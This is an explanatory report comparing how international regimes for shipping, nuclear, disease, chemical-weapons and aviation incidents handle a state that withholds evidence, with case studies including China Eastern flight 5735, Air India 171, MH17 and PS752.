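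A smaller case suggests that better instruments have not closed this gap. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, but no state reported an accident. In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Olivier Masson and colleagues used the measurements and weather data to trace the release to the southern Urals, and named the Mayak reprocessing plant as the likely source. Russia's state nuclear company denied that Mayak was responsible. The scientists could narrow down the place and the kind of process, but they could not inspect the plant.

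A state that objects to another's silence can seek consultations and then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state opted out of those procedures when it joined the Convention. The Convention has no other sanction.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and territories, require a state to assess a possible international health emergency within 48 hours of learning of it. If the event qualifies, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. It must then keep sending detailed information, including laboratory results, case numbers and, where possible, the source of the risk.

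Under the Regulations, WHO may use unofficial reports, such as news stories, messages from doctors or information from other governments, so it does not rely entirely on the host state's honesty. Before acting on one, it must consult the state concerned and ask it to verify the report. The state then has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledgement and to share the public health information it has. Other states must also tell WHO about evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller.

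WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and other WHO staff picked up a report on ProMED, an online outbreak-alert service. Alerted through these unofficial channels, WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020. According to WHO's timeline, China supplied it on 3 January, after the deadline.

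Under the International Health Regulations, the host state leads the investigation on its own territory. WHO can offer to help, including with an on-site assessment, but the state may decline, and the Regulations do not provide for entry without its consent. If the state declines, WHO may share the information it already has with other governments when the risk is serious enough. The Director-General may also declare an international emergency over the host state's objection, after taking advice from an expert committee.

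Amendments adopted in 2024 took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each state to designate a national authority for the Regulations, and set up an explicitly non-punitive committee to support compliance. They left out a 2022 United States proposal to give a state 48 hours to accept an offer of help, after which WHO would have had to share what it knew if the risk justified it.

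The inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 has depended on China's consent throughout. In early 2021 China admitted an international team to Wuhan for a joint study with Chinese scientists. The joint team judged a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", but WHO's Director-General said afterwards that its international members had struggled to get raw data. That July WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories, and China rejected the plan.

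WHO then formed a new expert panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In June 2025 SAGO reported that most of the available evidence, including published research, favoured a natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident. SAGO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories, but China had not supplied them. SAGO said the question would remain unresolved until more data became available. The group was divided, and three members asked for their names to be removed from the report.

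China denies withholding anything. In an April 2025 white paper, its government wrote that it had shared information openly and contributed greatly to the search for the origins of COVID-19. It cited the joint study's finding on the laboratory theory, accused the United States of politicising the issue, and called for the next stage of the search to take place in the United States.

Both accounts could be partly true, since China may have shared a great deal of data but not the items SAGO requested. The absence of those items does not show that a laboratory was the source, because a government might just as readily withhold embarrassing records about a market. But SAGO cannot properly test the laboratory theory without the laboratories' records, so the theory stays open whether or not it is true.

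Scientists abroad did recover some evidence without China's help. In early 2023 Florence Débarre, a French biologist, noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from swabs of the Huanan market to an international database. She and her colleagues downloaded the data and found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that had tested positive for it. The database then removed the data from public view at the Chinese researchers' request, but Débarre and her colleagues still had their copies. The data strengthened the case that susceptible animals had been at the market, but could not show that any of them was infected.

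### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives outsiders the strongest right of entry of the four regimes. Its 193 member states must declare any chemical weapons they possess and certain industrial plants, and accept routine inspections by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within ten days.

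It can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other state's territory, at a declared site or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours, three-quarters of its members vote against it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the host takes part in the decision. Unless the Council stops the inspection, the host has no right to refuse it.

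The host gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. Until then, the inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Once inside, they normally have up to 84 hours to inspect the site. The host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or removing sensitive papers, but it must offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion.

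No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has never been tested against a host determined to resist it. A government that requests one may reveal how it learned of the site, and it risks a retaliatory request. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used the notice period to move the evidence, the host can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a state that cheats cannot be sure that nobody will request an inspection.

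Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The next year, as reports of chlorine attacks continued, the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government's agreement. The mission had to establish whether attackers had used toxic chemicals, but it could not say who the attackers were. Although the government had consented, an attack on the mission's convoy in May 2014 forced it to abandon a visit to Kafr Zita.

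After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the mission judged the town too dangerous to enter. Its members went to a neighbouring country, where they attended autopsies, took samples from survivors and interviewed witnesses. They also analysed samples that others had collected in the town, including some that the Syrian government supplied. They concluded that people had been exposed to sarin or a sarin-like substance. Inspectors reached the site of the 2018 attack in Douma, but only two weeks afterwards.

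The main objection to this kind of work concerns the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample from collection to analysis. Russia and Syria argued that the OPCW could not rely on samples from Khan Shaykhun that its own staff had not collected. That concern is reasonable for any single sample, but weaker when blood tests, environmental samples from opposing sides and witness accounts all point to the same chemical, as they did at Khan Shaykhun. Two former OPCW inspectors raised a different objection to the finding on Douma, disputing how the organisation had interpreted the evidence. The OPCW stood by its conclusion.

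Assigning responsibility was harder still. In October 2017 a joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the following month Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Syria refused to deal with the new investigation team or let it visit the sites, so the team worked from interviews, samples, remains of munitions, satellite images and expert modelling. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

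The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any state. They can also refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. These powers did not open Syria's sites to inspectors, who gained much wider access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in.

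### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who must report? | Who leads? | Who may enter without the host state's consent? | What follows refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | The flag state, together with the coastal state if the accident is in its waters | The state they agree on; if they do not agree, each may investigate | Nobody; a coastal state needs no foreign consent to board a ship in its own port | Separate investigations by other states; IMO audits, but no penalty |
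| Nuclear accidents | The state responsible for the facility or activity, if a release may cross a border | The host state | Nobody | Consultation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |
| Disease outbreaks | The state where the event occurs; other states must report evidence of risks abroad | The host state, with WHO's help if it accepts | Nobody | WHO may share what it already knows and declare an emergency |
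| Chemical weapons | Every member state must declare its weapons and relevant plants | The OPCW | OPCW inspectors, after a challenge request that the Council does not block | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN |

### What makes outside access possible?

Outsiders reached the evidence in these cases either because the host state had agreed to let them in or because some of the evidence was already outside that state's control.

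Inspection rights are more useful when states agree to them before an incident than after one. States signing a treaty don't know which of them will later have something to hide, so they can accept inspections that a guilty government would refuse. Advance consent also makes a later refusal a breach. China could turn down WHO's plan to audit laboratories without breaking any rule on entry, because the International Health Regulations contain none. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must still be willing to request a challenge inspection, but a state that refused to admit the inspectors would break the treaty, and the other members could act on the breach without first proving what was inside the building.

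Foreign scientists don't need a state's permission to study evidence that has crossed its border, such as radiation, viruses and wounded people. From this they can often establish that something happened, what substance or organism was involved, and roughly where it came from. Evidence of the cause is more likely to be in a control room, a laboratory notebook or an employee's memory, and it stays in the country unless someone sends it abroad. The Douma investigation went further than most because the attackers left cylinders, damaged buildings and many witnesses, and inspectors had reached the site before Syria stopped cooperating.

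When a state has not agreed to give access and the decisive records stay in its territory, outsiders can do little except ask. SAGO was in this position with the Wuhan laboratories. It had expert members, WHO's backing and a precise list of what it needed, but more than five years after the pandemic began it still could not say how the virus first infected people.

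## How often are accident reports late or withheld, and what did China Eastern flight 5735 show?

In the most recent count, IATA (2026) found that states had completed 63% of their final reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as the Chicago Convention requires. Most of the final reports that states do publish come late.

### Why the published figures differ

Other figures go as low as 45%. Most also come from IATA, and they differ mainly because IATA counted at different times.

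| When IATA counted | Years of the accidents | Accidents | Accidents with a final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2018–2022 | 214 | 96 (45%) |
| Mid-2024 | 2018–2023 | 268 | 128 (48%) |
| Early 2025 | 2018–2023 | 269 | about 153 (57%) |
| Early 2026 | 2019–2023 | not given | 63% |

The 48% in an IATA presentation and the 57% that IATA (2025) announced in its next safety report cover almost exactly the same accidents. Between the two counts, states published about 25 more reports, some on crashes several years old. The lowest figure, from IATA (2023), was a little unfair to governments because it included accidents from late 2022 whose reports were not yet due. IATA now stops its count at 2023 because investigations often take more than a year. It has also changed what it counts as an accident, so the 63% may be based on a different list of accidents from the earlier figures.

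States had more time to finish their reports before each successive count, so the figures don't establish the improvement in compliance that IATA's director general sees. A fair test would compare the share of reports finished for each year's accidents after the same wait, such as two years.

The 63% is also a poor measure of punctuality. In 2023 IATA classed 96 reports as meeting the requirements, but states had published only 31 of them within a year of the accident, and 58 took one to three years. So about one accident in seven had led to a report on time.

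IATA counts accidents on commercial flights by aircraft of at least 5,700 kg in which someone died or the aircraft suffered major damage. AviationPros noted that it excludes events linked to conflict zones, which it treats as security matters. A government has an unusually strong motive for secrecy when its own forces may have shot down an airliner, so the real record of late or withheld reports is probably somewhat worse than the figures suggest.

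Most of the missing reports concern accidents that killed nobody, such as a tail striking the runway. But according to an IATA opinion piece on the 2018–2023 accidents, the 43% without a published report included 12 accidents that killed 242 people. If IATA counted China Eastern flight 5735, that crash accounts for more than half of those deaths.

In the newest count, completion rates ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa. North America reached 78%, Europe 75% and North Asia 67%. One or two reports can change the rate substantially in regions with few accidents. North Asia had the highest rate the previous year, at 75%, according to a copy of IATA's release in African Pilot.

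### Why reports come late or never

*Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), by three lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, names criminal proceedings as the most common source of delay. In states that put the prosecution first, safety investigators may have to stop work, lose access to evidence or hold back a finished report until the trial ends.

National security causes fewer delays, but they tend to be worse. Crashes in conflict zones, suspected attacks and cases involving intelligence make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report. Investigations also run into trouble when a state body is under suspicion, perhaps because the government owns the airline, runs air traffic control or certified the aircraft. Investigators who answer to the same ministry as that body have reason to go slowly or ask fewer questions.

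Some reports are late because investigators lack the specialists they need. Few countries have people who can study a fracture in a turbine blade or model how a fire spread, and an authority that borrows them has to wait its turn. Work also slows down when a state divides an investigation between several authorities. A government may also delay an embarrassing report, or issue interim statements that contain almost no information, because it expects no penalty.

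Neither Stovold and colleagues nor IATA give figures for how often each cause occurs. *The Safety Paradox*, by IATA's safety director, Searle (2026), says there is no single reason for the missing 37% and suggests that accidents have become so rare that many states have lost the ability to investigate them. Africa's low completion rate fits that explanation, at least in part. However, governments admit to a shortage of money or staff much more readily than to political interference. *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety*, an IATA article in the Oman Observer, similarly says that states cite capacity and resources but don't mention politics, though politics is sometimes a fair inference.

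A long delay can also be legitimate. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers needed nearly two years to find the wreckage. Investigators published three preliminary reports before their final report in 2012, which led to changes in aircraft parts, flight recorders and pilot training.

### The crash of flight 5735 and the work in Washington

On 21 March 2022 China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, was cruising at 29,000 feet between Kunming and Guangzhou when it went into a steep dive and hit a hillside in southern China. The crash killed all 132 people on board, all of whom were Chinese.

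China Eastern flight 5735 crashed in China, and the aircraft was registered there and operated by a Chinese airline. The aircraft was designed and manufactured in the United States, which was therefore the only other country with an automatic right to take part in the investigation. Annex 13 provides the fewest outside checks for domestic crashes of this kind.

The Chinese government also had an interest in the outcome, because it owns China Eastern. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which regulates the country's airlines, ran the investigation through one of its own divisions. That is hard to reconcile with the Annex 13 rule that investigators must be independent of the regulator.

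China cooperated with the Americans at first. It admitted a team from the NTSB, with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker and the US aviation regulator. Searchers had found the cockpit voice recorder two days after the crash and the flight data recorder four days later. Chinese investigators began examining the voice recorder themselves, according to Reuters' *China examines cockpit voice recorder from crashed airliner*. By 4 April it was in the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, according to AIN (2022), an aviation news service.

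*China Eastern MU5735*, from the aviation blog Fliegerfaust, describes the repairs to both damaged recorders, based on the file that the NTSB later released. One of the data recorder's six memory chips had shattered, and engineers recovered about 83% of the data from the other five. The voice recorder had broken connections and bent pins, and the first attempts to download it failed. Engineers then rebuilt its connector and recovered all four audio channels in excellent quality. The team included six CAAC staff and four NTSB engineers, and its download report is dated 1 July 2022.

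The NTSB then gave the audio files to the CAAC and kept no copies.

### What China published

The CAAC published a preliminary report on 20 April 2022, within the thirty-day deadline. It reported that the aircraft was airworthy, the crew were qualified, the weather was fine and there were no dangerous goods on board. Radio contact had been normal until the aircraft left its cruising altitude. The report gave no cause, which is usual at that stage.

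The first interim statement, in March 2023, was very short. It called the accident "very complicated and very rare" and promised further work. The second, in March 2024, was a little longer and found no anomalies in the aircraft, the crew's qualifications, air traffic control or the weather. The CAAC issued no statement for the March anniversary in 2025 or 2026.

In May 2025, according to a document that circulated on Chinese social media, the CAAC refused a citizen's request for information about the investigation because disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability" (AirlineGeeks, *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*). Aviation A2Z adds that the document cited two articles of China's disclosure regulations. A year later, journalists had not confirmed that the document was genuine. If it is, China had decided not to publish, and the missing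 2025 statement was more than an oversight. The anniversary rule in Annex 13 has no exception for national security.

CAAC staff had helped to recover the now-public recorder data by July 2022, so the agency already knew about the fuel switches when it issued its two interim statements, but it mentioned them in neither. The finding of "no anomalies" in the aircraft may well have been accurate, since the switches seem to have worked as designed. But readers could not have learned from it that someone had apparently turned off both engines.

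### How the records became public

The United States had filed a notice of difference with ICAO, so the Annex 13 ban on revealing findings and documents did not bind it. US law requires the NTSB to keep its records of a foreign investigation confidential until the final report is published or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, and then to release them.

The NTSB warned China before the two years were up. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial online copy of the agencies' emails, includes a March 2024 message from the American investigator Sathya Silva to Lin Hang, the head of accident investigation at the CAAC. She explained the law, said she expected media requests soon, and added that the flight data would be the most sensitive material. She wrote that the NTSB would prefer the CAAC to release any data in its final report, and asked whether that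 report was imminent. Lin agreed to discuss it in a virtual meeting, but the NTSB blacked out most of his reply before releasing it.

In January 2026, nearly two years later, a Chinese citizen requested the NTSB's records under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone ask for federal records. The NTSB answered on 29 April and posted the recorder report online on 1 May. According to Fliegerfaust, the agency found 2,818 relevant pages and released 1,959 of them, along with the flight data. It withheld the rest to protect company secrets, privacy and internal deliberations. The requester posted the documents online, and Chinese social media platforms soon began deleting posts about them.

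The release did not include the cockpit audio. The NTSB had no copy, and US law prohibits the release of any cockpit voice recording. The agency may release a transcript, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, but it left that to the Chinese authorities.

### What the flight data establish

The aircraft was at 29,000 feet when the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" within about a second of each other. The engines slowed and the autopilot disconnected. About three seconds later, someone pushed a control column sharply forward. The aircraft dived and rolled through at least one full turn while the control wheel moved repeatedly from side to side.

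The data recorder stopped 23 seconds after the switches moved, at about 26,000 feet. Both engines were off, so the generators had stopped, and the recorder had no battery. Until then, nobody had moved the switches back or tried to restart the engines, according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*.

These data make an ordinary engine failure very unlikely, because the engines lost speed after the switches moved. An accidental knock is also unlikely. The safety consultant John Cox told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that a pilot has to pull each lever out of its locked position before it will move. Neil Campbell, a former Australian investigator, called the movements a "deliberate event" in Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). Chen and Broderick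 report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

The recorder stored the positions of the controls, but not who moved them. There were three pilots on the flight, one more than usual. The two control wheels move together, so investigators cannot tell from the data whether the captain or the first officer made an input. Even the conclusion that a pilot acted, rather than someone else in the cockpit, is an inference, though a reasonable one.

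Experts are less certain whether there was a struggle. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thinks the back-and-forth movement of the wheel points to two people fighting for control. Cox agreed that the movement suggested a struggle but did not find the evidence conclusive (*Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, reprinted from the *New York Times*). One confused or panicking pilot might have moved the wheel similarly.

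The data also miss most of the descent. Flight-tracking signals, which anyone with a receiver can pick up, show that the aircraft fell to about 7,400 feet, climbed by more than a thousand feet and then dived again. The climb may mean that somebody was trying to save the aircraft. The data recorder had stopped long before then, so the voice recorder, which had its own battery, is the best remaining evidence of what happened in the cockpit.

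The flight data contain no evidence of motive. Commentators have speculated about one pilot's career, but the CAAC has not confirmed any of it. The audio might identify who acted, and the crew's medical and employment records might help explain why, but all of that evidence is in China.

### China's position

The CAAC has never given a cause or publicly accepted the theory of a deliberate act. In its last public account, from 2024, it said that it had found no fault in the aircraft and no problem with the crew's qualifications or health checks, and that the investigation was continuing. In April 2022 it complained that speculation had "gravely misled the public" and interfered with its work. It did not respond when reporters asked about the American release in May 2026.

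China has a reasonable case on some points. Annex 13 requires it to keep the cockpit audio from the public, so it breaks no rule by not releasing the recording. An investigator should also be slow to accuse a dead pilot based on 23 seconds of data. If the CAAC suspects a crime, it has to involve the security authorities, which can take time.

None of this explains the missing interim statements, which could have been very short and named nobody. The raw flight data also lack the automatic protection that the audio has. The two missed anniversaries, the reported refusal of 2025 and the omission of the fuel switches are together strong evidence that China is withholding findings. Its reason is unclear from this evidence, but it might be to protect the airline, to prevent public anger or to spare the families of the crew.

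If a pilot did crash the aircraft on purpose, other airlines need a full report to learn whether there were warning signs and whether the rules on who may be in the cockpit made any difference. Cox told the Associated Press that pilots often avoid seeking help for mental illness because they fear a long and difficult process to regain their medical certificates. A full report might have shown whether reluctance to seek help played any part in this crash.

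What the public learned depended largely on where copies were kept. US investigators had the flight data because the damaged recorder went to their laboratory, and the data became public under a US statute that applies whether or not China agrees. They had also heard the audio, or at least assessed its quality, but they returned every file.

### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Under Annex 13, India was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, as China had been for flight 5735, and the United States was again the state of design and manufacture. This case also centres on the fuel switches.

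India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau disclosed within about a month of the crash, in its preliminary report of July 2025, that both fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off. The bureau did not establish who moved them or why, and people have since argued publicly about whether it can be trusted to find out.

The captain's father, a campaign group called the Safety Matters Foundation and a law student have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation under its supervision. They argue that nobody can trust the inquiry without independent access to the cockpit recording. *Air India Crash* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the bureau opposes this and maintains that its investigation already follows the international treaty. The bureau also told the court that Indian law contains an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings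 to any outside committee or the public. That ban, as the bureau describes it, is stricter than Annex 13, which allows release after the balancing test.

The bureau had not issued its final report by the first anniversary of the crash, while it waited for an engine examination in the United States. In mid-July 2026 the government told the court that the investigation would finish within six weeks and a draft final report would be ready by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Draft final report on AI-171 crash to be ready by Oct* (2026). Later that month it promised to file the draft under seal in the first week of October, so that the judges could read it but the public could not. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) adds that the bureau had run four simulations requested by one of the petitioners, and that India's pilots' federation could submit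 its own material. Jain's *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that the federation wanted the bureau to consider an American firm's findings.

On 18 November 2026 there was still no public report. *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court the investigation was at its "fag end", denied any deliberate delay and asked for another two to three weeks to follow international protocols. He may have meant the period when other states comment on the draft. The judges agreed to wait, though the petitioners questioned the repeated delays.

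They have some reason to be suspicious, since the Indian government has missed its own deadlines more than once. Even so, the delay in India is easier to check than the one in China, because Indian officials have had to give reasons and dates in open court, in front of people who want to prove them wrong. The treaty gave outsiders no more power over India than over China, so most of the difference comes from India's courts and its government's willingness to publish an awkward fact early.

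The comparison is not quite even, because the Indian inquiry began three years later. Seventeen months after the China Eastern crash, China had also published a preliminary report and promised further work, but it had not told the public about the fuel switches.

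## What can other states do when the investigating state will not cooperate?

Other states cannot make an investigating state publish its findings, but they can publish their disagreement, persuade it to hand over some or all of the investigation, reconstruct the event from evidence it does not control, or start a legal case. Governments have tried all four since 2014.

### Publishing a dissent

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second Boeing 737 MAX to crash in less than five months. Ethiopia was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and its government owned the airline. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, to keep the work independent of the American manufacturer, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737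 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Investigators in France and the United States therefore knew the evidence well.

All three countries agreed on the main cause. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor failed just after take-off, MCAS responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

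Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, went little further. It gave MCAS as the single probable cause and listed ten contributing factors, all related to MCAS and Boeing, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The Americans and the French wanted it to also cover the first two minutes of the flight, before MCAS activated. In its comments, the BEA wrote that the crew had left the automatic throttle on when the warnings called for manual flying. The engines stayed at take-off thrust and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, which made the controls much harder to move. The BEA also criticised the airline for telling its pilots about MCAS only through a document system that could not show whether they had understood the information.

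The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had probably broken the sensor's vane. The evidence for a bird included tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in finding an outside cause. However, the Ethiopian investigators had not searched for bird remains where the sensor failed.

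Ethiopia sent the NTSB a first draft in 2021. The NTSB commented on it, found the revised draft inadequate, and sent longer comments that it asked Ethiopia to append. The final report contained only a link to the older comments, so the NTSB took the "unusual step" of publishing the newer ones on its own website (NTSB, 2022). The BEA published its comments about a week later. The NTSB (2023) later added that the final report included new information that Ethiopia had not given it a chance to review. Ethiopia had broken Annex 13, but the only consequence was this public criticism.

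Some relatives of the dead objected to the criticism. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died in the crash, feared that people would remember the bird and the pilots and forget that Boeing had built an aircraft that one failed sensor could bring down. He thought the procedures were so complicated that any crew would have made a mistake. Jeff Guzzetti, the former NTSB investigator, accepted that Boeing was responsible but thought Ethiopia was trying to hide failings by the crew and the airline.

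The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators both had reasons to be partial, since the NTSB represented the country that designed the aircraft and the Ethiopian investigators belonged to the government that owned the airline. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, so the French view makes the criticism of the Ethiopian report more convincing. It does not settle how much weight the crew's mistakes deserve.

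Readers can now compare the three accounts, although Ethiopia did not change its own. China had still not issued a final report on flight 5735 when the United States released its records in 2026, so there was no report to dissent from.

### Delegating the whole investigation

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. They came from 17 countries, and 196 of them were Dutch.

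Ukraine was the state of occurrence but was badly placed to investigate. Russian-backed separatists held the crash site. Ukraine's own forces also had the type of missile that investigators soon suspected, and its authorities had left the airspace open above a certain height. Within about a week, Ukraine delegated the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which under Annex 13 would otherwise have had only the limited rights of a state whose citizens had died.

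The separatists gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, who passed them to the Dutch, and Britain's AAIB extracted the data. Fighting kept the Dutch Safety Board from recovering wreckage until November. In its final report, in October 2015, the Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded just outside the cockpit, and that the missile had been launched from somewhere within a 320-square-kilometre area of eastern Ukraine. The Board also found that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close its airspace, which Ukraine's own investigators might have been more reluctant to report.

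Ukraine delegated its authority over the investigation to the Board, but this gave the Board no authority over Russia. Although Russian representatives took part, Russia supplied only a video of a radar screen and told the Board that it had not kept the underlying data. It produced other radar data in September 2016, almost a year after the final report.

The Board left the question of who had fired the missile to a separate criminal inquiry by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder. Russia called the ruling "scandalous" and said it would not extradite its citizens, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

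### Reading the recorders in a third country

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. Something damaged the aircraft near Grozny, and the crew flew it across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

Kazakhstan was therefore the state of occurrence, although the aircraft had been damaged in Russia. Azerbaijan was the state of registry and of the operator, and Brazil, where Embraer built the aircraft, was the state of design and manufacture. Delegating an investigation only helps if the other states trust the body that takes over. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said his government had rejected a proposal to give this investigation to the Interstate Aviation Committee, a regional body based in Moscow, because Russian officials dominated it.

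Kazakhstan kept control of the investigation but sent the recorders to Brazil's air accident investigators, who extracted the data within weeks while investigators from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Russia were present. This made it hard to claim later that one of the interested governments had altered the recordings. Brazil left the analysis to Kazakhstan.

In February 2025 Kazakhstan's preliminary report described holes in the tail and foreign metal fragments in the wreckage but did not identify their source. The flight recorders could show when the controls failed and what the crew said, but not who had fired at the aircraft, what the operators saw on their radar, or why the airspace around Grozny was still open. The records that would answer those questions were in Russia, mostly with its armed forces. Russia had a duty to supply them on request, but Kazakhstan could not force it to open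 military files.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, apologised to Aliyev three days after the crash but did not accept responsibility. In October 2025, before Kazakhstan had published a final report, he said that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. The admission followed months of public pressure from Azerbaijan. The physical evidence probably helped, because the damaged tail was outside Russia, where other governments could examine it. If the aircraft had crashed near Grozny, Russia would have had the wreckage, the recorders and the right to lead the investigation.

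### Reconstructing the event from outside

Iran had all of those advantages when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. The Boeing 737 had just taken off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, and all 176 people on board died. For three days Iran denied that a missile was involved, while Canada and other governments said they had intelligence suggesting one was. Iran then admitted that its military had fired two missiles, as CTV News' *Iran challenges four countries in UN court over jet it downed* recounts.

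Iran did let foreigners see some of the evidence. Canadian investigators visited Tehran and examined wreckage, and in July 2020, six months after the crash, the recorders went to the BEA's laboratory in Paris. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, attributed the shootdown to an air-defence crew that mistook the airliner for a hostile target after misaligning its equipment. Iranian officials have called the shootdown "human error", according to IranWire's *Iran Taken to UN Court Over Downed Passenger Jet*.

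The report did not satisfy Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. It explained how one crew might have made the mistake but not why Iran had let airliners take off while its air defences were on high alert, hours after it had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. It also said little about the commanders who had put the crew in that position.

Canada had already set up its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021. The team used intelligence, satellite images, public videos and Iran's own statements. It found no evidence that Iran had planned to destroy the aircraft, which contradicted a theory many of the families believed. But it held Iran's civil and military leaders responsible for keeping the airspace open and for poor command and control of their air defences.

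The Canadian team could not question the missile crew or inspect Iran's military records, so it had to infer much of what happened inside the chain of command. Some of its evidence was also classified, so readers have to trust Canada's description of it. But the team rejected the theory of a planned attack, a finding that partly favours Iran. This makes its work more credible, because a report written only to accuse Iran would probably not have rejected that theory.

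The reconstruction gave the families a more complete explanation than Iran's and gave Canada a documented position for its claims against Iran. However, it did not lead Iran to release any new records.

### Taking the dispute to court

In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over flight 17 before the ICAO Council, under the dispute procedure in Article 84 of the Chicago Convention. According to the American Society of International Law, they alleged that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

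The Council voted in favour of the Netherlands and Australia on 12 May 2025, more than three years later, and issued its formal decision on 30 June. It had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states (ICAO, 2025). The two states also wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. The Dutch foreign minister welcomed the vote, above all for what it meant to the victims' families (Government.nl, *ICAO Council*, 2025).

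Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It contested the Council's jurisdiction, choice of law, findings of fact and procedure, according to AP (2025). *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines another part of the dispute, whether Russia can rely on that article, which preserves states' freedom of action in war.

Russia also says the investigators were biased and ignored Ukraine's role. Its foreign ministry complains that the Council refused to hold a full international investigation of its own and accepted the criminal investigators' work on trust. The ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in November 2026 that the Council's decision was frozen and the appeal had reached the merits stage, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report from the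 Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. The Chicago Convention does suspend such a decision during an appeal. The bias complaint is weaker, because the Dutch Safety Board's investigation included Russian representatives and criticised Ukraine over its airspace.

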